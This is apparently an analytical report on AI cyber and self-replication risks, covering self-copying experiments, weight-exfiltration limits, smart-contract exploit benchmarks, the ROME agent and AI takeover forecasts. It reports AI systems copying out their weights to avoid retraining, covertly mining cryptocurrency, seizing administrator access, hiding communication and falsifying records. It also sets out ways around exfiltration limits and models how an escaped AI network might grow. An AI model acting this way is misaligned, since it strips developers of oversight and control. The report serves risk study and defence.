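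The three Claude models are some of the best evidence so far that a model can have one of these abilities without another. Opus 4, released in May 2025, broke in every time but almost never got a copy running, usually because it failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, could do both. Between the two, the models improved mainly at ordinary system administration, such as moving a very large file and installing software. A test that measured only whether the models could break into the target would have shown no improvement.

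However, the target was so easy to break into that the models' scores on that step had no room to improve. Breaking in might well be the harder part if the server were well defended. Also, when the Qwen models failed after breaking in, it was typically because a transfer timed out or the agent ran out of context (the limited amount of text a model can work with at once). Better software around the model might fix both problems.

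The developers' safety policies now give self-copying less weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, made it only a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. These changes would be reasonable if hacking tests also measured the ability to self-copy, but Palisade's figures suggest that such tests can miss a large change in that ability.

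Palisade deliberately made its targets vulnerable. Each had a single simple flaw and no defensive software, and stored a credential for the server in a place where real web applications rarely keep one. Palisade also gave the agents each target's address. Air and colleagues suspect that the main difficulty in real life would be finding servers that an agent can reach and break into and that have graphics processors suitable for running large models.

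The model the agents copied was also much easier to obtain than a leading commercial one. Claude and GPT ran on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed the largest Qwen model instead. Its weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and anyone can download them. Some agents worked this out on their own and downloaded them from Hugging Face. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can break in and set up a copy elsewhere, but not whether it can steal guarded weights from a laboratory, which Claude or GPT would have to do before copying itself.

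The copies could continue the attack. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and installed itself in turn on machines in the United States, Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. But in a more controlled version, the largest Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. If those rates held for an uninterrupted chain, all three steps would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

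Import AI (2026) describes a related prototype, a worm built by researchers from Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere. The worm spreads from machine to machine and runs open-weight models on the computers it takes over. These models then plan an attack for each new target. There are only forecasts of what many such copies could achieve together.

People set the aim in both Palisade's experiment and RepliBench. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about a model escaping by itself. That seems right for now, at least for open-weight models, which a criminal can download. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found no model that tried to copy itself spontaneously.

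But a model's willingness can change with its circumstances. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took the opportunity to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The researchers staged the opportunity, and it required no hacking, so the experiment is evidence only about willingness. Together with Palisade's results, it suggests that one model might have both the willingness and the skill, though no experiment described here has found both in the same model.

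### A terabyte through a narrow exit

Weights are unusually large for something a thief might want, and defenders can make use of that. Suppose that Tarn's model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and that each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, it leaves the building in

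8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 80,000 seconds,

or about 22 hours. An intruder who starts on Friday evening has the whole file before anyone returns to work on Monday.

Now suppose that Tarn lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the server. The same file takes

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes a day = 100 days.

As long as the limit stays in place, hacking skill does not shorten the wait. An intruder who discovered a zero-day needs the same 100 days as one who guessed a password.

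The wait also gives Tarn many more chances to notice. If it has an independent 5% chance each day of spotting the transfer, an intruder who needs one day has a 95% chance of going undetected, while one who needs 100 days has a chance of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. In practice the days are not independent, so the slower intruder's real chance is higher. Monitoring that cannot detect an intruder on the first day may still be unable to on the fiftieth.

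The limit protects smaller models much less. Copying out Palisade's 119-gigabyte file would take 12 days under the same limit. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were on the internet for 11 days before the company understood what they were doing. In 11 days, a thief could take 110 gigabytes, about a ninth of Tarn's model but nearly all of Palisade's.

A thief could also shrink the file by storing each parameter in half a byte, which would cut the wait to 50 days but would usually make the model somewhat worse. A company with many customers may keep copies of its weights in ten datacentres, and a thief with access to all of them could instead take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in 10 days. The company therefore has to limit the total amount of data leaving all its sites combined.

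RAND reports that its experts disagreed heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. Both could be right about different models. At roughly four bytes per token, 10 gigabytes a day is enough for about 2.5 billion tokens of plain text. Tarn's 200 staff would never notice the limit, but a popular public service might exceed it. A strict limit is therefore easiest to apply to a model that its developer has not released, such as the research model that most of the July agents ran on.

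This assumes that the intruder can't change the limit. If it is a setting on an ordinary machine in the same network, anyone who gains administrator rights there can switch it off, and the wait falls from 100 days back to 22 hours. Hacking skill would then be enough. The July agents did something similar when they took administrator control of the package service that stood between them and the internet.

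RAND therefore recommends that hardware enforce the limit at SL4. If nobody can reconfigure the device over the network, an intruder has fewer options, such as persuading or bribing an employee to change it by hand or carry out a disk. A state can attempt both, while a model could attempt the persuasion but would need a willing accomplice for anything physical. The model could also look for a less well-guarded copy of the weights. For this reason, RAND warns that a single forgotten copy can make good security elsewhere pointless.

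Laboratories also sometimes have to move weights themselves, for example to a new datacentre, so somebody must be able to approve an exception. An outside group would have to deceive or impersonate that person. A model that prepares such transfers as part of its work might only need to add a destination to the list, without breaking into anything. Hamza Chaudry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, suggests in a paper printed with the Federation of American Scientists' report that a second person approve every export of weights. This would help against both the outside group and the model, provided the second person checks where the data is going.

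A limit on outgoing data protects only large files, such as a model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how behind advanced models. A spy can pass on some of these in a short conversation, and a state with its own datacentres could use them to train a similar model without stealing the weights. The limit also wouldn't protect Tarn's bank account or the town's water, because a fraudulent payment or a command to a pump takes up only a few kilobytes.

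## Stealing money and computing power

An intruder would find stolen cryptocurrency much easier to keep than a bank payment stolen at Tarn. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. It can hold funds and lend, exchange or pay them out without an employee's approval. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the code often gets the money in a single transaction, at an address that anyone can create without showing identification. There is usually no bank that can reverse the transaction.

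An agent can also rehearse the theft. Most of these contracts have public code, and anyone can copy the blockchain as it stood at a given moment and attack the copy. Researchers use such copies to measure how many dollars a model could have stolen.

### A profit of $218

Xiao, Killian and colleagues published measurements of this kind in December 2025, from a project for the research training programmes MATS and Anthropic Fellows. Their test, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models each had eight attempts at every contract, with an hour per attempt. Together, the models exploited 207 of the contracts (51%), and the simulated takings totalled $550.1 million.

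Models may have read about the older thefts in training. On contracts that attackers exploited only after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19, about 56%, and took up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that sum. The amount taken depended mainly on how much money a contract held, and hardly at all on how complex its code was. Skill still made a difference. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by draining every pool of money that had the same flaw.

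These sums are not profit, because the researchers had picked contracts they knew to be vulnerable, and a thief would also have to pay to search sound ones. To estimate that cost, Xiao and colleagues began with 9.4 million contracts added to one blockchain over six months. They kept the 2,849 that managed actively traded tokens, had public code, and had at least $1,000 available for trading, none of which had known flaws. In October 2025, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found two flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218.

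The expected profit on each contract searched is

p × V − c,

where p is the chance of finding a flaw that pays, V is the average amount it pays, and c is the cost of one search. With p = 2/2,849, V = $1,847 and c = $1.22, the takings average about $1.30 per contract and the profit about 8 cents.

A profit that small could easily have been a loss. If GPT-5 had cost 6.3% more to use, there would have been no profit. Finding fewer flaws could also have led to a loss. If a search of this size finds two flaws on average, and finds are independent, it will find one or none about 41% of the time, and one flaw of average value does not cover the cost. The $3,476 cost also excludes the researchers' labour.

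If a datacentre GPU, the kind of processor that runs large models, rents for $2 an hour, the $218 profit buys 109 GPU-hours. A model whose weights fill a terabyte needs at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and probably 16 in practice, so the money would run it for just under seven hours. Palisade's much smaller Qwen model could run on two GPUs for a little over two days.

A real thief would also have had to compete with other people exploiting the same flaws. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, an attacker used it to take about $1,000. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money exposed by the other flaw, an anonymous volunteer rescued it and returned it to its owners.

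### How far the economics have moved

Models have since become much better at writing exploits for flaws that someone has already found. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a test that the company built with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm. The test contains 117 serious flaws from 40 security audits and scores agents separately on finding flaws, repairing them and using them to drain funds. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on draining funds, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier.

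OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed the test and found that at least four of the flaws labelled "high severity" could not be exploited in practice. OpenAI itself warns that widely used contracts undergo more scrutiny than those in the test and may be harder to exploit.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) raised a more serious doubt in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. They collected 22 real thefts that happened after mid-February 2026, too late to be in any of the models' training data. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 incidents they could grade. But when five agents each had up to six hours per incident to carry out a profitable attack, all 110 attempts failed. An agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail on all 22 incidents about one time in ten, so luck could explain one agent's failure but is unlikely to explain all five.

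Two months later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reported nearly the opposite for a newer model. On an updated SCONE-bench built from 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026, Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 vulnerabilities and took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next best model.

Mythos Preview is stronger than the models Peng and colleagues tested, but the set-ups also differed. The original SCONE-bench started each agent with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, far more than a thief would normally have. Some attacks need a lot of capital, for example to distort a price. A thief without it can take out a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within one transaction, but then has to fit the loan into the attack. Peng's agents had to prepare their own funds, and they often failed to put together the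 sequence of approvals, loans and other steps. SCONE-bench also counted the best of eight attempts. These differences make the gap between the two results less surprising, but nobody has run the same models under both sets of rules to measure how much each difference matters.

Neither result supports a forecast of steady growth. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the amount Anthropic's newest models stole in simulation doubled every 0.7 months, a rate that would multiply it by about 145,000 over a year. A few high-value contracts account for most of the total, and a model that already exploits every flaw in the test has little room left to improve.

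*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, reports that GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million from 200 historical cases at a cost of $2.39 per case, or about $120,000 for every dollar spent. But each agent received the contract's address, the type of flaw and the function that contained it. In a separate task without those hints, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the function and the type of flaw only 37.5% of the time, even though it had been told that the contract was vulnerable.

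The three terms in the profit formula have probably moved in different directions since October 2025. The cost of a search, c, should have fallen, because Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit dropped by about 70% over four generations of Claude. If the cost of the whole search had fallen by as much, the profit would have been about $2,660 instead of $218. But most of the money went on contracts in which the agent found nothing, and those searches may not have become cheaper at the same rate. Better models also extract more money from each flaw, which raises V.

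The chance of a find, p, is harder to predict. A stronger model notices more flaws, but other thieves can use it too, and owners can use it to check their contracts before publishing them. None of the four newer studies searched a large set of contracts without known flaws, so they measure how much a thief could steal but not the profit left after paying for the search. The best models probably now make a profit on such searches, but the only measured profit is still the $218.

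An agent could also lose money on nearly every search and still pay for its hardware with one successful theft. In the 539 historical thefts for which Huang and colleagues could calculate a profit, the median profit was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, the median profit would rent 16 GPUs for about 64 days.

### What followed the Bybit theft

Around 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. According to Coinlive's *Bybit Hack Fallout Grows As Over $1.4B In Crypto Still Being Tracked*, the hackers allegedly compromised a developer's system at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. They then altered what Bybit's staff saw on their screens, so the staff approved transfers that looked valid.

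The smart-contract tests do not measure the ability to deceive people or steal the keys to a wallet. SCONE-bench excludes thefts that depended on either, because its agents were not equipped to carry them out. An agent could therefore do very well on the test and still be unable to rob a company like Bybit.

The hackers had the money immediately, but anyone could see on the public ledger where it had gone, and any company that handled it could refuse to pass it on. They therefore split it up and exchanged it. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that by 20 March they had converted 86.29% of the stolen ether, Ethereum's currency, into bitcoin, which is harder to trace. The bitcoin was spread across 35,772 wallets, according to Coinlive. Some of the money then went through mixers, which pool many people's coins to hide where each came from.

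Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published a tally of the stolen money on 21 April, which ForkLog reproduces. It showed that 68.57% was still traceable, 27.59% was untraceable and 3.84% was frozen. About a month later, Invezz (2025) reported that about $644 million (46% of the $1.4 billion total Zhou gave) had become untraceable and $63 million (4.5%) was frozen.

Three months after the theft, the hackers had lost less than a twentieth of the money to freezes, and the part that investigators could follow was shrinking. Tracing stolen coins does little good unless they reach a company willing to freeze them. But laundering costs money, and the Wilson Center expected far less than $1.5 billion to reach the North Korean government.

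Much of this work would suit an AI system, because exchanging coins and spreading them over thousands of addresses is tedious and software can do it without meeting anyone. The last step, turning the coins into ordinary money, is harder for a program. Zhou said that the untraceable funds went mainly through mixers and then to platforms where people trade directly with one another. An AI system that wanted hardware could skip this step if it found a provider that accepted cryptocurrency and asked few questions.

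An AI would also have reason to steal small amounts, which could be easier to keep than a fortune and still pay for a few weeks of computing. The FBI asked companies to help against the Bybit hackers, but a theft of $3,694 is unlikely to prompt a worldwide search.

### Customer data from South Korean banks

Breaking into a bank is a much less direct way to get money. A series of break-ins at financial companies in South Korea came to light starting on 30 September 2026. They affected at least seven institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026).

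Investigators reportedly found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-language tool that directs several AI agents to look for weaknesses and work out possible attack routes. The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) reports that ARTEX can connect to models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, told the newspaper that people would struggle to attack so many institutions within days. He also cautioned against blaming China based on the tool's language.

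The speed alone is weak evidence, because conventional scanning programs are also fast. The traces of ARTEX are better evidence, but they do not show how much the agents did without help. According to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*, one official called the use of the tool "highly likely", but the authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks. Smalley describes the break-ins as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. That claim is doubtful, because the espionage group that used Claude in 2025 had financial institutions among its targets.

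The attacker entered the banks' networks through peripheral systems, which Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI hackers target Korea's banks, trigger industrywide security review* identifies. At Shinhan Bank, a service for loan brokers exposed data on about 25,000 customers. The entry point at KB Kookmin Bank was a system that let staff work on their phones (119 customers), and at Hana Bank it was a system for sales staff (89 customers). The attacker did not obtain financial transaction data, and none of these reports mentions stolen money.

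Nobody has identified the attacker or established what they wanted, so we can't tell from this case whether the agents could have reached the payment systems. But it shows how a bank's separate systems can protect its money after one of them fails. A flawed smart contract has no second system to protect the money, because the flawed program itself makes the payments.

The data may still be worth money. Someone who knows a customer's name, income and loan limit can pose convincingly as the bank by phone. But that requires a second crime against each customer, and the bank or the customer may notice. Claude Mythos 5 also had trouble turning access into money, on a smaller scale, when it got into a security company's systems but could not raise the money for a phone number.

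### The ROME agent

The best-known report of an AI system taking computing power for itself concerns ROME, an open-source agent developed by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes training ROME with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a reward for success strengthens whatever it did. ROME practised in sandboxes, where it could use tools and run code.

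Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected a burst of forbidden activity from the training servers. It included probes of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by performing calculations for a blockchain. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the activity recurred over several training runs, and when the team compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records, it consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. The model's logs contained the actions that led to the traffic.

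ROME opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside computer. This type of connection can let the outside computer back in through the firewall. The team also reports that ROME diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining. ROME had not been asked to do either, and neither was necessary to complete its tasks.

The Axios headline, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), goes further than the paper. The connection to an outside computer fits the milder form of containment escape, but the paper doesn't describe any copying of weights, and the model kept running on its developers' machines. The team later tightened the model's restrictions and changed its training. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' questions.

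The developers observed the firewall's alerts, the actions in the logs and the match in time between the two, which together make an outside intruder unlikely. Their explanation of the behaviour is an inference. The paper calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, which suggests that mining or the outside connection somehow served the model's goals. But the paper doesn't identify a goal that they served, and says that the tasks did not require them. Its account of the incident also doesn't include a transcript, the amount of money involved, the wallet's owner or the number of episodes.

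There are more mundane explanations for the mining. ROME's training material included examples of command-line work from developer forums, and it may have imitated a mining script from them. It may also have installed a software package with a hidden miner, in which case the logs would still show ROME taking the action that started the mining. Knowing who owned the wallet would help distinguish these possibilities. If the coins went to a stranger, ROME gained nothing, and the stranger may have been the real thief. Repeating the episodes without the suspect packages would also help.

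If the developers are right, the case is evidence that an agent can take computing power without much hacking skill. ROME already had access to the servers, and mining software and outgoing connections are ordinary tools. It was not an especially capable agent, scoring 24.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. Testing ROME on a cyber range would probably not have predicted this behaviour.

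Mining is also an odd choice for an AI system that needs computing power. It turns that power into money, and GPUs tend to earn less from mining than they cost to rent. A system that wanted to run copies of itself would do better to use the GPUs directly.

### Rented and hijacked machines

A model that has left its developer's servers can rent hardware or take over somebody else's. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 16 GPUs needed for a terabyte of weights cost $768 a day, or about $23,000 a month. Paying for that with the profit from searches like the one in October 2025 would take more than 100 searches a month. One search covered six months of new contracts on one blockchain, so there would be far too few contracts for that many searches. But a single theft of $3.5 million would pay the rent for more than 12 years.

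Rented machines are well suited to the work because the GPUs are identical, sit next to one another and exchange data quickly, and the provider repairs them. But the provider may ask for identification, and it can switch the machines off if it learns that the payment was stolen or notices what is running on them.

An AI can use hijacked machines without paying rent or showing identification, but suitable machines are hard to find. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took over another customer's application at Modal and used it to run commands. A machine that can do that or relay traffic may still be useless for running a large model, and most office computers have little or none of the kind of memory a large model needs.

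Suppose a thief finds 125 office computers whose graphics cards have 8 gigabytes of memory each. Together they can just hold a terabyte of model weights. To produce one token, intermediate results have to pass through all 125 computers in turn. If each transfer takes 20 milliseconds, the transfers alone take 2.5 seconds per token, or about 42 minutes for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The chain also breaks if any computer drops out. If each one has a 99% chance of staying on for an hour, the chance that all 125 do is only about 28% (0.99¹²⁵).

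Spare machines would make the chain more reliable. The chain could also work on many answers at once, so it might be good enough for an unhurried search of smart contracts. It would be far too slow for an intrusion in which the defenders are responding. A smaller model would avoid most of these problems because it fits on one or two good GPUs, but it would usually be a weaker hacker.

The most useful machines to hijack are those of companies that already run large models. These companies have the right GPUs in the right arrangement, but they also pay for every hour of use and have staff who know what the machines should be doing. Unlike an outside thief, a model inside such a company could run unauthorised copies of itself on its developer's hardware without renting machines or sending its weights elsewhere, so neither a cloud provider's identity checks nor a limit on outgoing data would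 stop it. The developer would have to notice that some of its GPUs were doing work nobody had ordered, as Alibaba's team did only after the firewall had raised an alert.

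## The forecast of a self-sustaining network of hacked machines

An AI that had escaped its developer's servers could run more copies of itself on GPUs, either rented with stolen money or in machines it had hacked. Those copies could steal more money and hack more machines. If each round brought in more resources than it used up, the network would keep growing and might eventually be able to do damage on a national scale. Escape, power acquisition and attacks on infrastructure would then each make the others easier, and no single company could switch the network off.

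Nobody has reported such a network outside a laboratory. The forecasts combine steps that researchers have observed separately with steps that forecasters have to assume.

### Amodei's warning

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. One of his fears is a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled by a single operator. He writes that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027) a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", and that the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

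Amodei's wording is more careful than some of the coverage. He introduces the idea with "it's my worry" and gives no probability. He describes a hypothetical swarm that would be more capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face and about as badly aligned. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, quotes the passage in full but shortens the period to "half a year" in his opening sentence.

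Amodei worries for two reasons. He thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. He also thinks the Hugging Face attack did little damage only because the agents were not capable enough to do more. His argument also depends on alignment and security not improving much in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written in November, Amodei (2026) says that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do, and rejects the idea of a fixed chance of disaster. The forecast is therefore about what could happen if companies carry on as before. This makes it hard to test, because if no botnet has appeared by September 2027, he can reasonably credit the precautions.

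Anthropic's CEO has an interest in the forecast, since his company sells AI models and promotes itself as the careful developer, and he acknowledges that critics accuse it of hype. But the larger problem is that the forecast doesn't explain how a takeover would happen. Several security professionals complained about this in Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and expensive because it consists of many different networks and technologies. She also wanted to know what "take over" would mean in practice.

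Where the swarm's agents would run also matters. They could stay in a datacentre and send commands to small programs on the hijacked machines, as the operators of ordinary botnets do. Almost any computer can run such a program, even a home router, but if the developer shut down the agents, nobody would be directing the infected machines. Or the agents could run on the hijacked machines themselves, which would then need powerful GPUs. Only this second kind of botnet could sustain itself. Amodei's phrase "persistent botnet" could mean either kind.

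### Agents built to keep going

In 2024, METR analyzed the self-sustaining version, which it called "rogue replication". It found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue agents, and thought authorities would struggle to shut down a population running on many hidden clusters of hardware. The analysis was theoretical, and models could then do far fewer of the necessary steps than they can now.

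Analysts have since described an agent that could do this, which they call a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA. It would plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. At a minimum, it would match ten experienced hackers working for several months with a budget of up to $1 million, which is roughly the level of a sophisticated criminal group. To keep operating on its own, it would have to perform five functions besides hacking, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face performed parts of all five.

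| Function | What the July agents did | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain infrastructure | Ran commands and stored files on other companies' machines | GPUs outside OpenAI to run on |
| Coordinate | Divided up work on a message board | A channel that its owner could not close |
| Acquire money and computing power | Collected credentials and took over machines | Any reported income |
| Avoid detection and shutdown | Got back online after OpenAI's repairs | A way to survive the end of their runs |
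| Adapt and improve | Shared exploits and techniques | A way to train a better model |

There is more evidence for coordination than for the other functions. Franzen reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had earlier taken over a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki and posted about 18,000 times under more than 3,700 identities. Researchers then found at least ten other websites that OpenAI's agents had used in the same way, so closing one message board evidently does not stop agents from communicating for long.

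The analysts expect states to have HACCAs first, because building one takes money and expertise. They expect contractors that work both for governments and for themselves to come next, and criminal groups to follow as costs fall. The contractors may take fewer precautions against losing control. Security companies could contribute by accident, because they already build agents that test their customers' networks, and criminals could abuse these as they have repeatedly abused Cobalt Strike, an earlier testing tool.

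The analysts do not expect the first HACCAs to escape control, because a runaway agent would have to support itself, stick to its own objectives and resist everyone trying to shut it down. In their hypothetical story, set in 2029, an American intelligence agency gives a HACCA access to its own weights so that it can practise making backups inside a sandbox. The agent then escapes through an unknown flaw. Because it already has access to its weights, it does not have to steal them, which would be one of the harder steps for a commercial model.

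A military agent might be built to attack a power grid, which an escaped agent has no obvious reason to do. Dubber and Lazar argue that states will use such agents to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies because the threat of civilian suffering is useful for coercion. Small states without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off from its networks. Both motives would push states to deploy agents before fully testing them.

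Dubber and Lazar also compare these agents with armed drones. A drone that goes out of control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, whereas software can copy itself and keep attacking. That is true of a small worm, but an agent that depends on a large model also needs GPUs and electricity. Somebody has to pay for these, or the agent has to use them without their owner noticing. The comparison would be much stronger for a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

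### Dates

The analysts who defined HACCAs put their arrival at around 2028 to 2030, by extending trends in which the length of task that models can complete doubled every 7 months for software and every 8 months for hacking. They call this a naive extrapolation. A rough calculation shows how far it is from Amodei's date. Suppose that one hacker's share of the smallest HACCA operation is three months of work, or about 480 hours, and that the best models of April 2026 could reliably do eight hours' worth. The gap is then a factor of 60, or

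log₂(60) ≈ 5.9 doublings.

At one doubling every 8 months, models would close the gap in early 2030. At one every 4.7 months, AISI's newer estimate, they would close it in August 2028. To close it by September 2027, they would need a doubling every 2.9 months.

The eight-hour figure is a guess, because AISI had run out of harder tasks. Amodei might also reply that the old trends no longer apply, and that a swarm can split a three-month job into many short ones. A botnet of badly defended machines requires much less skill than a HACCA, which has to succeed against well-defended ones. So his date is conceivable for a large botnet that agents control from a datacentre, but it looks very early for one whose agents run on the machines they capture.

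### Cotra's route through the developer

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, sees a shorter route to a takeover that needs no botnet. Writing in a personal capacity, she compared the attack with the cases of reward hacking that were public six months earlier, in which single agents edited a test or read an answer file, and said it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the attack, more than a thousand agents worked on projects that outlasted individual agents, and some tried to falsify the records of their actions.

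In her account, AI agents take over the AI company first. She thinks that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will likely be capable of a rogue deployment, in which they secretly keep running inside the company for their own purposes. The agents could then weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to these models, the group could come to control the development of its own successors. By then governments and armed forces might depend on the same models, and the group could seize power over them too.

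This is also a feedback loop, but the company supplies everything an escaped agent would have to steal. It buys the GPUs, pays for the electricity and trains the better models. That removes most of the practical difficulties of running on hacked machines.

One reader listed ways to take over the world, such as nuclear weapons, an engineered disease or an army of robots, and objected that most of them would probably not be available to an AI within six months. Cotra then expanded her argument, and a second reader took her to mean that only the rogue deployment would be possible in six months, with a takeover coming later if at all. This reading fits her text and answers the objection about timing, but Cotra gives no dates or probabilities for the later steps. Each of those steps depends on the one before it, so a reader can think the first step is likely and still find the whole sequence improbable.

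Another reader asked why OpenAI had not run its test on a computer with no network connection. That would have prevented the July attack, but it would be less effective against a rogue deployment. Agents that help run a company or train its next model need access to its internal network, and from there they could do what Cotra fears without using the internet.

A third reply is that the agents may only have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, and found that communicating and hiding information helped. If so, they would have little reason to keep a secret deployment going for months once the tasks were done. This does not explain all of their behaviour well, because Cotra saw agents help the group when it did nothing for their own tasks. Still, helping fellow agents for a few days is very different from pursuing a shared aim through several generations of models.

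Cotra admits that these agents were not trying hard to hide from people. She thinks they easily could have, but that is conjecture, and in Irregular's tests GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evading detection than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was a much better hacker. Her "50%" is an impression based on two data points six months apart, and the second comes from an unusual test with impossible tasks and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Still, the first step of her sequence seems plausible, because in July agents had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters for hours.

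### When the network would grow

For a network outside the developer's servers, growth depends on how quickly each copy makes others and how long it survives. If a copy sets up r new copies a day and lasts L days before somebody shuts it down, it produces

R = r × L

new copies over its lifetime. The network grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1, as with an infectious disease.

Suppose a copy needs 10 days on average to find suitable hardware and start another copy there, so r = 0.1. If copies last 20 days (L = 20), R = 2, and 100 copies become about 100,000 after ten rounds. If defenders find each copy after 8 days, R = 0.8, and only about 11 copies are left after ten rounds. OpenAI needed 11 days to understand what its agents were doing on the internet, and if defenders took that long to find each copy, R would be 1.1. Nobody has measured r or L for a real network, but the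 calculation shows why modest changes in defence could decide whether the network grows or shrinks.

Hardware mostly affects r. In the last step of Palisade's controlled self-copying chain, agents succeeded 6% of the time, which implies about 17 attempts per new copy. But Palisade had given them the addresses of suitable servers. The number of such servers an agent could find on the internet is unknown, and the forecast is sensitive to it.

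Attackers who rent computing power don't have to search for it. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute told Sabin that the need for models and computing power is a "leash" that ordinary botnets never had. The provider of a commercial model can watch attackers and cut them off, while attackers who use open models have to pay for the hardware.

The price of hardware may restrain the agents less than Lee suggests. One set of 16 GPUs costs $768 a day and can serve many agents at once. If it serves 50, a swarm of 1,200 agents needs 24 sets, which cost about $6.7 million a year. Two thefts the size of the largest in the SCONE-bench simulations would cover that. A provider can refuse to serve the agents, which is a bigger restriction than price. A realistic search for such thefts made a measured profit of only $218, so the idea that stealing could fund the swarm's growth is mostly an assumption.

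Malicious users have also switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Sabin. Open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best ones in the summer of 2026. If a developer's model could run Amodei's botnet 6 to 12 months after his essay, and the lag stayed the same, anyone could download a comparable model 10 to 19 months after the essay. A criminal could then start the network deliberately, even if no misaligned swarm escaped.

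A large model spread over hijacked office computers would be slow. At 2.5 seconds per token, an intrusion that required an agent to write 100,000 tokens would take almost three days. A self-sustaining network would therefore probably run the model at a few well-equipped sites and use thousands of weaker machines to relay traffic. The weaker machines would be easy to replace, but the network would stop if defenders found the sites with the GPUs.

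A network of this kind also could not easily train a better model, because training takes a great many chips in one place. An escaped model can write better tools for itself and learn from its failures, but its weights would soon be out of date, and within a year defenders might be using models several generations newer. The network could install newer open-weight models as they appeared, but defenders could do the same. The agents in Cotra's account are inside a developer, so they don't have this difficulty training a better model.

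### Shutdown, patching and rivals

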